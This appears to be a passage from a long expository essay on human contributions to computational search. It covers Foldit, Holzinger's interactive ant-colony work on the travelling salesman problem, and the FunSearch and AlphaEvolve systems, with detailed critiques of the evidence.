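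Scientists in Baker's group had meanwhile developed almost the same method, Fast Relax, but hadn't yet published it. Earlier programs had also softened the repulsion, but Fast Relax and Blue Fuse both lower and raise it repeatedly. Khatib and colleagues tested both methods and Classic Relax, the group's standard method since 2002, on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse reached lower energies than Classic Relax in much less time, but Fast Relax did better still.

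Fast Relax had the advantage of Rosetta's full routines, so Khatib and colleagues also rewrote it with only the tools available to players. This version did worse than Blue Fuse in runs under 200 seconds and better in longer ones. Players ran Blue Fuse for 122 seconds on average, so it was the better method for their purposes.

Anyone can read and run Blue Fuse, but it captures only part of what its users knew. Players also had to judge which recipes to run, where and when, and Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that produced a top model without human help. Recipes that polish the backbone piece by piece are useless on a stretched chain, because the backbone will have to change completely. Many rebuilding recipes require the player to choose the region. Top players saved certain recipes for the end of a puzzle, while most players used the same recipes throughout.

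### A virus protein and 56 new ones

Foldit became famous for a protein whose structure scientists had failed to solve, a protease (an enzyme that cuts other proteins) from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues had good crystals and X-ray measurements (*High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, 2011). But these measurements record only part of the information needed to locate the atoms, and crystallographers often supply the rest by starting from a roughly correct model.

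None of the available models was close enough. Gilski and colleagues tried the known structures of related proteases and a model of the same protein from another kind of experiment. They also tried a Rosetta-based program with an outstanding record on difficult cases. Foldit players then produced more than a million models, and the same program found the structure using one of them. Scientific American's *Online Gamers Help Solve Protein Structure* reports that this took the players up to three weeks, while ChemistryViews reports ten days.

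Compared with the final structure, the players' model was no more accurate in the core of the protein than the related proteases were. The players helped by getting the position of a loop called the flap roughly right, whereas it was wrong in the related proteases. Researchers hoped the structure would help them design drugs against HIV, whose protease is similar. This is a single success, though, and it depended on an automatic program to test the players' models against the X-ray data.

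Players later took on the reverse problem of designing a protein that doesn't exist in nature. They had to choose both a shape and a sequence that would fold into it. According to the review *Protein engineering* (2026), a chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. The first designs exposed weaknesses in the game, and the developers analysed the top-scoring designs and revised the game many times.

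According to *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), researchers made synthetic genes for 146 of the Foldit players' designs and put them into bacteria. In 56 cases (38 per cent), the bacteria produced a soluble protein that folded into a stable structure. The 56 proteins had 20 different overall folds, one of them unknown in nature. The researchers determined four of the structures in detail, and all four were nearly identical to the players' models. The 38 per cent applies only to the designs chosen for testing, since players had made more than ten million models, as *Recent advances in de novo protein design* points out. The experiment shows that amateurs could design working proteins, but not that they were better at it than a program, because it had no matching set of automatic designs.

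### After AlphaFold

In 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. It learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, and doesn't search move by move for the lowest-energy shape. For many natural proteins its predictions are about as accurate as an experiment, and crystallographers now often use them as starting models. The monkey virus protease would not be a fair test of AlphaFold 2, because that structure has been in the archive since 2011.

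Machine learning models now also do the two protein design jobs that the players did by hand. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, generates new protein backbones from random noise, and the group's ProteinMPNN chooses amino acid sequences to fit them.

Protein folding is therefore no longer a good example for Holzinger's argument. The 2010 puzzles showed that people could beat one automated protocol of that time, but not that the problem needed people. NP-hardness didn't stop AlphaFold, because it works from regularities in natural proteins and doesn't guarantee the lowest energy for every conceivable chain. People contributed to AlphaFold's success mostly through the decades of experiments that filled the archive.

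Foldit players now help to correct that archive. Many of its entries contain errors because scientists have to fit atoms to blurred maps of where the electrons are. In 2016, *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reported a contest in which a team of players fitted a protein to such a map more accurately than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025), Petrides, Joosten and colleagues gave players a week on each of 58 poor entries and received about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. For each entry, they ran PDB-REDO, an automatic correction program, on the original and on the best player model.

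Starting from the player model gave better overall structural quality in 43 of the 58 cases, with far fewer clashing atoms in most of them. The fit to the X-ray data showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four. The game rewards good geometry as well as fit, which may explain the difference. PDB-REDO, the program the players were competing with, deliberately makes only low-risk changes. Some of the winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automated tools, and Petrides and colleagues conclude that automatic fitting could improve considerably. The puzzles were still running in October 2025, with a weekly check for new results to add to the PDB-REDO databank.

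*Drugit* (Scott, Smethurst and colleagues, 2025) describes how players have also designed small molecules as possible starting points for drugs. Over ten rounds in 2021 and 2022, they looked for molecules that attach to a protein called VHL. Chemists reviewed each round and adjusted the score. The first round had no penalty for greasy molecules, and players designed far too many of them. The chemists added a penalty, and the next round's molecules were in a better range of greasiness.

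Players submitted about 6,500 compounds. Computational filters and expert judgement reduced these to 19, and the experts altered some of the designs. Tests confirmed that one compound attached to VHL, but at least 180 times more weakly than the highly optimised molecule the game started from. The player who designed this compound had no formal training in medicinal chemistry. Six of the 19 came from an experienced medicinal chemist on the evaluation team who had played in his free time, and none of those attached.

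The successful design's score hadn't stood out, and the researchers found that Rosetta's energy score poorly predicted whether a compound would attach. In the 2010 puzzles, by contrast, the score was reliable and the search was the weak point. A better search doesn't help much when the score is wrong, so people can still contribute here. But the players were guided by that same score, and identifying the one design that worked took chemists and laboratory tests.

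## Students and artificial ants on the travelling salesman problem

In the search for drug molecules, Foldit players could raise their score without getting closer to a compound that worked. The travelling salesman problem avoids this difficulty because the score is the length of the tour. Holzinger and his colleagues used it to test their claim that a person can improve an algorithm's results by intervening while it runs. They reported three studies between 2016 and 2019, all using ant colony optimisation.

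### How artificial ants build a tour

Real ants can find a short path to food without anyone directing them. As an ant walks, it leaves a trail of a chemical called pheromone, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trails. Ants on a short path complete more trips in the same time, so the trail on that path grows stronger and attracts more ants.

In the algorithm, each artificial ant builds a complete tour one city at a time, and the pheromone is a number stored for every link between two cities. An ant in city i goes to an unvisited city j with probability

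pᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼ · (1/dᵢⱼ)^β / Σ τᵢₗ · (1/dᵢₗ)^β

Here τᵢⱼ is the pheromone on the link, dᵢⱼ is its length, and the sum covers all the cities l that the ant hasn't visited yet. The parameter β sets how strongly the ants prefer nearby cities. Suppose β is 2 and an ant can still go to P, Q or R:

| City | Distance | All links have equal pheromone | Link to R has twice as much | Link to R has five times as much |
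|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 km | 76% | 73% | 64% |
| Q | 2 km | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| R | 4 km | 5% | 9% | 20% |

*Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2016) builds on Ant Colony System, a version in which the ants often skip this lottery. The ant draws a random number between 0 and 1, and if the number is no higher than a threshold q₀, it goes to the city with the largest value of τ · (1/d)^β. With a threshold of 0.9 and equal pheromone, the ant in the example would go to P about 98 per cent of the time.

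Two formulas change the pheromone. After finishing a tour, an ant applies the local update to every link it used:

new τ = (1 − ρ) · τ + ρ / (n · L_initial)

Once all the ants have finished, the program applies the global update to the links of the best tour so far:

new τ = (1 − ρ) · τ + ρ / L_best

The factor 1 − ρ represents evaporation. If ρ is 0.1, a tenth of the old pheromone disappears at each update. Here n is the number of cities, L_best is the length of the best tour so far, and L_initial is the length of the starting tour, which the program can build by always going to the nearest unvisited city.

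Suppose there are 14 cities, the starting tour is 4,000 km long and the best tour so far is 3,500 km long. Every link starts with a pheromone level of 1 / (14 × 4,000), which we can call one unit. In these units, 1 / L_best is 16. One global update therefore raises a link on the best tour from 1 unit to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 units. If an ant then uses that link, the local update lowers it to 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.35 units. The local update makes popular links slightly less attractive, which helps stop the ants from all building the same tour. *The Generalized Traveling Salesman Problem solved with Ant Algorithms* (2013) describes a form in which each ant applies the local update while still building its tour.

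### How well people find short tours

The case for adding a person to this process rests on experiments in which people solved such problems by themselves. For *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) ran a two-week championship for students in Chile. In each of 28 problems, the students built a tour by clicking on dots that represented cities. They then saw how much longer their tour was than the best possible one, and could try again as often as they liked. To reach the next problem, they had to come within 5 per cent of the optimum. Of the 68 students who entered, 28 managed this on every problem, and the analysis covers only those students.

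The students submitted 6,441 tours and practised for 2.6 hours on average. Their last tours were significantly shorter than their first. On one of the larger maps, a student found the best tour at the sixteenth attempt. Simulated annealing, an automatic method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, took about 1,600 steps on the same map in the best of 1,000 runs. Acuña and Parada point out that the student may have considered many other tours without submitting them.

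To study how the students improved, Acuña and Parada compared each new tour with the student's best earlier one. They took the share of kept links that belong to the optimal tour and subtracted the share of removed links that do. For example, if a student keeps eight links, of which six are optimal, and removes four, of which one is optimal, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Random changes would average zero, and the students scored significantly higher, so they tended to keep the good parts of a tour. Their scores fell by up to 3.8 per cent for every eight attempts at the same map, perhaps because they ran out of ideas.

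The shortest tour on a flat map never crosses itself, and it visits the outermost cities in order. Acuña and Parada tested whether the students were picking at random among tours with these two properties. On 20 of the 21 maps small enough for this test, the students' tours differed significantly in length from such random tours.

These results are impressive, but they come from people selected for doing well. The feedback also depended on knowing the best tour. Acuña and Parada had computed it before any student saw the problem, by enumerating tours on the smaller maps and running a solver called Concorde on the larger ones.

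People may also follow a simple rule much of the time. Holzinger and colleagues describe experiments by Best and Simon in which people usually moved to the nearest city. A program that always does this builds longer tours than people do, but Best and Simon brought it close to human performance by adding a plan for the overall shape of the tour.

### A hint about fourteen cities

For the 2016 study, Holzinger and colleagues built a web page that made the ant algorithm a glass box. The thickness of each blue line shows the amount of pheromone on that link, and a green line shows the best tour so far. The user can pause the ants, choose two cities, move a slider to change the pheromone between them and let the ants continue.

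The demonstration used a standard map of 14 cities in Burma. Each ant built one tour per iteration. With 20 ants and 250 iterations, the ants were unlikely to find the best tour by themselves. Their chances improved with 40 ants and 500 iterations. With only 20 ants and 250 iterations, they still had "a high probability" of finding the best tour if a user intervened after iterations 10, 60, 100 and 150, each time adding pheromone between cities 1 and 10 and reducing it on the surrounding links.

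Holzinger and colleagues concluded that three interventions reduced the number of iterations from 500 to 250, although they list four interventions elsewhere. The reduction in tours is even larger, because the longer automatic run also had twice as many ants. It built 40 × 500 = 20,000 tours, compared with 20 × 250 = 5,000 in the guided run.

This was a demonstration, not a controlled trial. Holzinger and colleagues give no success rates and no number of runs or users, so we can't tell how high the "high probability" was. They also knew beforehand that the link between cities 1 and 10 was on the best tour. The demonstration suggests, as one would expect, that a correct hint helps the ants, but it can't show that someone who didn't know the answer would have picked that link.

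The pheromone a user adds to a link fades as ants use the link, even if the hint was correct. With ρ at 0.1, each ant that uses the link removes a tenth of its pheromone above the starting level, so only about 35 per cent of the user's addition remains after ten ants. The link keeps its advantage only if it becomes part of the best tour so far, because the global update then renews its pheromone. Otherwise the user has to add the pheromone again.

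### Solving small maps exactly

Nobody needs ants, or human hints, to find the best tour of 14 cities. Dynamic programming can find it without checking every tour.

Suppose a salesman starts in city 1, visits cities 2 and 3 in some order and arrives in city 4. He has taken either the path 1–2–3–4 or the path 1–3–2–4. The cities he still has to visit are the same in both cases, so the program can keep the shorter path and forget the other. Let C(S, j) be the length of the shortest path that starts in city 1, visits every city in the set S and ends in city j, which belongs to S. Then

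C(S, j) = the smallest value of C(S without j, i) + dᵢⱼ

where i can be any other city in S. The program works through the sets with one city, then those with two, and so on. When S contains all the cities except city 1, it adds the link back to city 1 and picks the shortest result.

With 14 cities there are at most 2¹⁴ sets, 14 choices for the last city and 14 for the one before it, which gives the usual estimate of 14² × 2¹⁴ = 3,211,264 steps. The actual number is smaller because city 1 is fixed and both i and j must belong to S. Not counting the first and last links, the program makes 13 × 12 × 2¹¹ = 319,488 additions.

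An ant building a tour of 14 cities evaluates 13 possible next cities, then 12, and so on, for a total of 91 evaluations. The 5,000 tours in the guided run therefore required 455,000 evaluations. Even with the right hint, the ants did more work than an exact method needs, and they still couldn't guarantee the best tour.

Each additional city roughly doubles the work of dynamic programming, but other exact methods can handle larger maps, including branch and bound, which CORELS also uses. For a lower bound, the program can set one city aside, connect all the others by the shortest possible network, and add the two shortest links to the city it set aside. Every tour is a network of this kind, so no tour can be shorter than the shortest such network. Held and Karp showed how to tighten this bound by giving the cities weights. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Road Trips* recounts that they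 proved in 1970 that a 12,955-mile tour of 57 American cities was the shortest possible. According to a bibliography from the University of Waterloo, they also solved a map of 64 random points.

Holzinger and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a person can guide the ants intuitively on maps of about 10 to 150 cities. They didn't test this range, and exact methods could solve maps in the lower part of it by 1970.

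### Advice in place of pheromone

In 2017 Holzinger and colleagues changed how the user guides the ants. A user who adds pheromone directly might add too much, so in the new version only the ants change the pheromone. The user instead fills in a table, the Human-Interaction-Matrix, with the probability that an ant in one city should go straight to another. The Human-Impact-Factor describes how an ant applies this table at its current position.

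In their example, an ant is in city C. The user has set the probability of going to B to 50 per cent and of going to E to 10 per cent.

| Next city | Ants' own probability | User's setting | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | none | 30% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 10% | none | 10% |
| E | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The ant draws a random number between 0 and 1. It goes to B if the number is below 0.5 and to E if the number is between 0.5 and 0.6. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, the ant uses its own rule to choose between A and D. That rule makes A three times as likely as D, so the ant goes to A in 30 per cent of all cases and to D in 10 per cent.

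A and D keep their original probabilities because the user's settings for B and E add up to 60 per cent, the same as the ants' own probabilities for those two. The user has only moved ten percentage points from E to B. The 10 per cent setting halves the probability that an ant will go to E, though the user may have meant it to encourage visits. Once a link has a setting, the ants can no longer choose that link by themselves, so the setting is also a maximum. If the ants had learned to go to B 90 per cent of the time, a setting of 50 per cent meant to encourage them would make them go there less often.

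The settings also don't evaporate, so the user doesn't have to repeat good advice, but bad advice stays in effect until the user removes it.

The experimental section of the 2017 preprint works through the example above and describes a draft of the interface. It doesn't compare guided and unguided ants, although according to the abstract the experiments demonstrate the effectiveness of the approach. For larger maps, Holzinger and colleagues suggest dividing the cities into clusters, solving each one and connecting the results. They illustrate this with two copies of the Burma map side by side. This is a sensible heuristic for clusters that are far apart, but the best tours of two clusters don't always combine into the best tour of the whole map. Louis and Tang also had users divide large maps and reconnect the pieces, and used a genetic algorithm to solve each piece. They reported that this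 greatly reduced the computing time.

### Traveling Snakesman

The group's third study, published in 2019, finally compared many runs with and without a person. Students played a browser game called Traveling Snakesman, in which they steered a snake to eat all the apples as fast as possible. The apples represented the cities of a travelling salesman problem. As the snake moved from apple to apple, it changed the pheromone in an ant algorithm running in the background.

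This time the researchers used a variant called the MAX–MIN Ant System. It keeps each link's pheromone between a lower and an upper limit, starts all links at the upper limit, and resets the trails if the search stops making progress. These features encourage the ants to explore widely before they settle on a tour. The program first ran five iterations. Each time the snake reached an apple, the program quintupled the pheromone on the link the snake had just travelled and ran five more iterations. For each game, the researchers also ran the ants once without a player.

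The Snakesman players did not know that they were guiding an algorithm. In 2016 the user could watch the pheromone and decide which link to change, but a Snakesman player saw only a snake and some apples. The search was a black box to the players, even though they were in the loop.

Twenty-six students played 95 games on three levels of increasing difficulty. The table's game counts per level come from the statistical tests, which cover 94 games. The percentages were calculated from the published averages.

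| Level | Games | Average tour, ants alone | Average tour, ants with player | Reduction | Researchers' rescaled figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 4.49 million | 4.38 million | 2.5% | 0.139 |
| 2 | 27 | 36.28 million | 35.84 million | 1.2% | 0.102 |
| 3 | 28 | 44.25 million | 43.23 million | 2.3% | 0.081 |

The researchers converted the distances to a scale from 0 to 1 before calculating the improvements in the last column, so the figures of 14, 10 and 8 per cent are not percentages of the tour length. They don't give the formula, but the usual method assigns 0 to the shortest tour and 1 to the longest. On level 1, the average tour became about 114,000 units shorter, which is 2.5 per cent of the average length. If the longest and shortest tours differed by about 816,000 units, the same reduction is 0.139 of that difference.

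The published numbers for levels 2 and 3 are inconsistent. The researchers tested each level by dividing the average improvement by its standard error to get a value called t. Values above about 2 count as significant, and rescaling the distances shouldn't change t. Calculating t from the published averages and standard deviations gives 7.5, 3.2 and 6.2 for the three levels, but the study reports 7.5, 4.3 and 3.3. Either some of the figures for levels 2 and 3 are wrong or the tests used different data from the averages. All of these t values would still be significant.

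A more serious problem is that the tests treat the average of the automatic runs as exact, when it is an estimate from a few dozen runs that varied about as much as the guided ones. Accounting for this reduces t to roughly 4.9, 2.1 and 4.8, so the improvement on level 2 is barely significant. On one of the three levels, the ants alone found the shortest single tour.

Even these values are probably too high, because they were calculated as if every game were an independent result. There were 39 games on level 1 but only 26 students, so some students must have played it more than once. If a few of them were good and played often, they could account for much of the improvement. The researchers would have needed to average each student's games first, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between students.

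### What the players contributed

The researchers first multiplied the pheromone by two, which had no significant effect. They tried several other values and settled on five. Larger factors made the results worse, because a single mistake by the player misled the ants too much. Tuning a parameter like this is fine, but the final comparison should use new games. If the researchers chose the factor using the same games they analysed, the results look better than they should, as they would in a drug trial that tried several doses and reported only the most successful one.

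The study also can't separate the effect of the players' insight from the effect of adding pheromone to almost any sensible tour. The MAX–MIN Ant System starts with equal pheromone on every link and changes it slowly. At the game's evaporation rate of 2 per cent, a link that receives no new pheromone still has 90 per cent of its original amount after five iterations. A fivefold increase is much larger than any difference the ants have produced by then, and could help simply by making the ants concentrate sooner on one reasonable tour.

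A program can also produce a reasonable tour, for example by always going to the nearest apple. In the earlier example with cities P, Q and R, multiplying the pheromone on the link to the nearest city by five raises the probability of going there from 76 to 94 per cent. The researchers could have given the ants this kind of help. If the results had matched the students', there would be no reason to credit human insight. Boosting the links of a random tour would have shown what the extra pheromone does when the advice is worthless.

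It is also unclear how much of the advice came from the players themselves. In one version of the game, the program recommended the next apple by choosing the link with the most pheromone. A player who followed the recommendation only repeated the ants' existing preference at five times the strength.

The players' tours were longer than the ones the ants found with their help, so the players weren't just giving the ants better solutions. The researchers suspect that people see the overall layout at a glance, and that this gives the ants a useful direction. This may be right, and it would agree with Acuña and Parada's finding that people tend to keep the good parts of a tour. But the nearest-apple explanation fits the Snakesman results equally well.

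The researchers compared the guided ants only with the same ants running alone, not with a strong solver. In 2016 they had written that ant algorithms work best in combination with local search methods such as 2-opt. Automatic refinements have also achieved improvements in the range of 1 to 2.5 per cent. *Large-Step Markov Chains for the TSP Incorporating Local Search Heuristics* (Martin, Otto and Felten, 1991) combined local search with random sampling. This method improved on 3-opt, which exchanges three links at a time, by over 1.6 per cent, and on the more powerful Lin–Kernighan heuristic by 1.3 per cent. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the guided ants, because the maps and starting methods were different.

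The ant algorithm pauses while the player steers the snake to the next apple. An automatic run could use those seconds for many more iterations, so a fair test would also compare the two methods after equal time.

### Claims about complexity and priority

Holzinger's group has repeatedly claimed that human input can reduce the complexity of NP-hard problems. A hint can't change a problem's complexity class, but the claim could mean, more modestly, that the work grows more slowly with the number of cities when a person helps. To test this, researchers would have to measure how long guided and unguided searches take to reach equally good tours on larger and larger maps.

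None of the three studies did so. The 2016 demonstration used a single map, the 2017 preprint made no comparison, and the Snakesman study measured the length of the tours, not the work needed to find them. The group also estimates that people lose their overview beyond about 150 cities. If so, human guidance would stop helping just as the growing number of tours becomes a serious problem, unless dividing the map into clusters works well.

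The group also claimed in its 2017 preprint to have made the first attempt "to introduce totally external guidance to a working, solving process", and made a similar claim in the Snakesman study. But people and computers had worked on the travelling salesman problem together since about 1970. In a method developed by Krolak, Felts and Marble, the computer organised the data so that a person could solve the problem more easily. Together they handled maps of 100 to 200 points with a modest amount of computing time. Krolak, Felts and Nelson (1972), in *A Man-Machine Approach Toward Solving the Generalized Truck-Dispatching Problem*, applied the same approach to delivery trucks. Holzinger's group cites an experiment by Acuña and Parada, whose references include the travelling salesman work by Krolak, Felts and Marble.

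Holzinger's work may be new only in letting people change the pheromone of an ant algorithm. Holzinger's users changed the search while it was running, whereas Krolak's computer prepared the problem for a person. But users of the MERL route-planning program could already stop and redirect a search in 2000.

In the 2019 journal version of the 2017 preprint, Holzinger and colleagues repeat their claims about complexity and priority and conclude that their model "successfully improves the quality of the solutions". The paper still includes the worked example with city C and still has no comparison with unguided ants. The Snakesman researchers planned a larger experiment, with some levels designed to favour people and others to favour the algorithm. Neither that experiment nor an independent replication seems to have been published.

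## Programs found by language models that mathematicians can read

In the Snakesman study, nobody could separate the players' insight from the effect of the extra pheromone. People's contributions are easier to trace in FunSearch, a system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch produces short computer programs, and the researchers recorded what they noticed in the code and how they changed the search as a result.

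### How FunSearch works

FunSearch suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. A person writes an evaluator, which scores solutions, and a skeleton, which is a program with one function missing. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, writes the missing function, whereas Foldit players wrote their recipes themselves.

1. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
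2. The language model writes a third version.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the result. It discards functions that run too long or give invalid results.
4. The others go into the database and can appear in later prompts.

The database is divided into separate groups of programs called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. This helps the search escape local minima, as the memory does in tabu search.

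The published results took about a million samples from Codey, a model trained on code that was not changed during the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't think Codey used much information about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophy paper, likewise classes the method as a form of enumerative search, which generates candidates and tests them.

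### A cap set of 512 vectors

A cap set is a collection of vectors of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. (2,2) cannot be added, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3). None of the other four vectors can be added either, and no cap set in two dimensions has more than four members. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only for up to six dimensions, and in six dimensions it is 112.

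The skeleton for this problem builds a cap set greedily. It gives every vector a priority, then goes through them from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The result is always a cap set, so the priority function only affects its size. The starting function gives every vector the same priority. If the program takes the vectors in dictionary order, it collects exactly those made of 0s and 1s, which gives 4 vectors in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

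FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets in three to seven dimensions. In eight dimensions, it found one with 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496, though only four of 140 runs reached that size.

People can accept this result without trusting the language model. Any two vectors determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer only has to check 130,816 pairs. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) uses the case to argue that an opaque model can lead to mathematical knowledge once a person has verified its output. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would be less convincing. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that any model trained since FunSearch appeared may have the record-breaking program in its training data.

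The priority function behind the 512 vectors has about thirty lines, mostly conditions that multiply the score by numbers such as 1.5 or 0.5. It would be hard to tell from these what the cap set looks like, but several lines compare an entry near the start of the vector with one near the end. This clue helped the researchers rewrite the set by hand as four groups of 128 vectors. The first group consists of the vectors without zeros in which at least two of these three pairs of entries match: the second and the last, the third and the second to last, and the fourth and the third to last. Exactly half of the 256 vectors without zeros meet this condition.

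### A symmetry in the code

Reading another program led to a better result on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. If cₙ is the largest size in n dimensions, the capacity C is the smallest number that cₙ^(1/n) never exceeds, so every cap set gives a lower bound on C. The 512 vectors in eight dimensions give about 2.18, less than the 2.20 from the 112 vectors in six dimensions.

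Mathematicians get better bounds by combining small cap sets into large ones. The simplest way is to write every vector of one set after every vector of another. Two copies of the four-vector set above give 16 vectors in four dimensions, where the largest cap set has 20. An admissible set describes a more efficient combination. It is a collection of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s that all have the same number of non-zero entries, though no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three of the vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and either a 1 or a 2.

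FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors, each with 12 entries, seven of them non-zero. This is the maximum size, with one vector for each way to choose seven positions out of 12. The set raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the priority function and saw that it compares each entry with those four and eight places before it. It therefore treats the 12 positions as four groups of three, with the first, fifth and ninth positions forming one group. They found that rotating the three entries within any group, in all the vectors at once, leaves the admissible set as a whole unchanged.

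They restricted the next searches to sets with this kind of symmetry. For vectors with 12 entries, the symmetry sorts the 531,441 possible vectors into 14,641 families. Accepting or rejecting whole families takes about 36 times fewer decisions, so the researchers could move on to longer vectors. The table shows the successive bounds that Romera-Paredes and colleagues list.

| Lower bound on C | Source | Entries per vector | Non-zero entries |
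|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn, 1994 | 90 | 89 |
| 2.2173 | Edel, 2004 | 10 | 5 |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell, 2022 | 11 | 7 |
| 2.2184 | FunSearch | 12 | 7 |
| 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 15 | 10 |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 24 | 17 |

About four fifths of the improvement over 2.2180 came after the researchers noticed the symmetry. They recall in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the smaller search space quickly led to much larger admissible sets. This is better evidence that human input helps than the map of Burma, where the person giving the hint already knew the best tour. Here nobody knew the answer, and anyone can check the symmetry in the published code. Restricting the search to symmetric sets was still risky, because the best admissible sets might not be symmetric.

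The mathematical progress was small. The best known upper bound on C is 2.756, so FunSearch closed about 0.4 per cent of the gap between the lower and upper bounds. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted and its contribution to mathematics was not unusually great.

### Packing bins

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also applied FunSearch to online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must pack them into as few bins as possible, placing each one without knowing what comes next. Two common rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the bin with the least room that still fits the item.

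The next table shows how many more bins each method used than a lower bound on the number needed when all the items are known in advance. Of the standard test sets, OR1 has the fewest items and OR4 has the most. Most items in the Weibull sets are medium-sized.

| Method | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
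| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

One of the programs FunSearch found is a few lines long. It gives every bin a score of 1,000 and subtracts the bin's free space multiplied by the gap the item would leave. It then multiplies the tightest bin's score by the item's size and subtracts the fourth power of that bin's gap.

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have 55, 90 and 150 units of free space. Their scores are −43,625, −3,500 and −15,500, so the item goes into the bin with 90 units. Best fit would choose the bin with 55 and leave a gap of 15, which is useless if no item is smaller than 20. If there were also a bin with 42 units free, it would score 36,624 and the item would go there. The program uses the tightest bin only when the fit is very good, and otherwise leaves a gap large enough to use later.

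### Readable code that experts couldn't explain

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, by which they meant easier to read than a list of numbers. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) applied a stricter test to two of FunSearch's other bin-packing programs, asking whether a reader can predict what a program will do.

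The first, c12, is a chain of if-then rules for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. Reading it was enough to work out its behaviour. It puts each item in a bin where the gap left would be at most 7, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the first bin where the gap would be more than 21, and it never leaves a gap between those sizes. About half of its lines do nothing useful.

The second, c14, was written for the Weibull items. It computes a score for each bin from a formula, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez couldn't see from the code what this achieves, so they compared c14's decisions item by item with those of worst fit, which chooses the bin with the most room. They found that c14 usually opens a new bin when worst fit would leave a gap of less than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They had to experiment much as they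 would with a black box. In Lipton's terms, c14 is simulatable but not decomposable, because its parts have no intuitive meaning.

Herrmann and Pallez used this analysis to build a simpler rule with two thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for a useful gap. With suitable thresholds, it beat c12 by 0.71 per cent and c14 by 0.12 per cent on average. Choosing the thresholds takes minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez chose them separately for each distribution of item sizes, so the tiny lead over c14 may partly reflect tuning. They concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may also have helped. They confirm that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had described the general strategy correctly, so people had learned something from reading the programs.

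The FunSearch programs also work less well outside the conditions they were evolved for. With fewer than 90 items, best fit does better than c12. Herrmann and Pallez cite a 2025 study by Sim and colleagues, which found that many heuristics written by language models do poorly on other distributions. Herrmann and Pallez add that nobody seems to have studied the distributions used for FunSearch before, so it had beaten only general-purpose rules.

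The bin-packing results don't show whether new routing heuristics would match specialised programs such as Hybrid Genetic Search, or whether human guidance would improve them. To answer the first question, researchers would have to compare the programs on new maps with the same running time. To answer the second, they would have to evolve heuristics with and without expert advice.

### AlphaEvolve

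In May 2025, DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call an evolutionary coding agent. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any language, and it needs thousands of samples from a language model, while FunSearch needs millions. The person still supplies the evaluator and can also put advice in the prompt.

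One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications of individual entries, and Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of 54 matrix sizes and matched it for 38.

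Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying out its formulas, but that doesn't explain where the coefficients come from. *ResearchEVO* (2026) claims that no human can explain why they are optimal, but its developers, who built a rival system, didn't test whether mathematicians could make sense of the coefficients.

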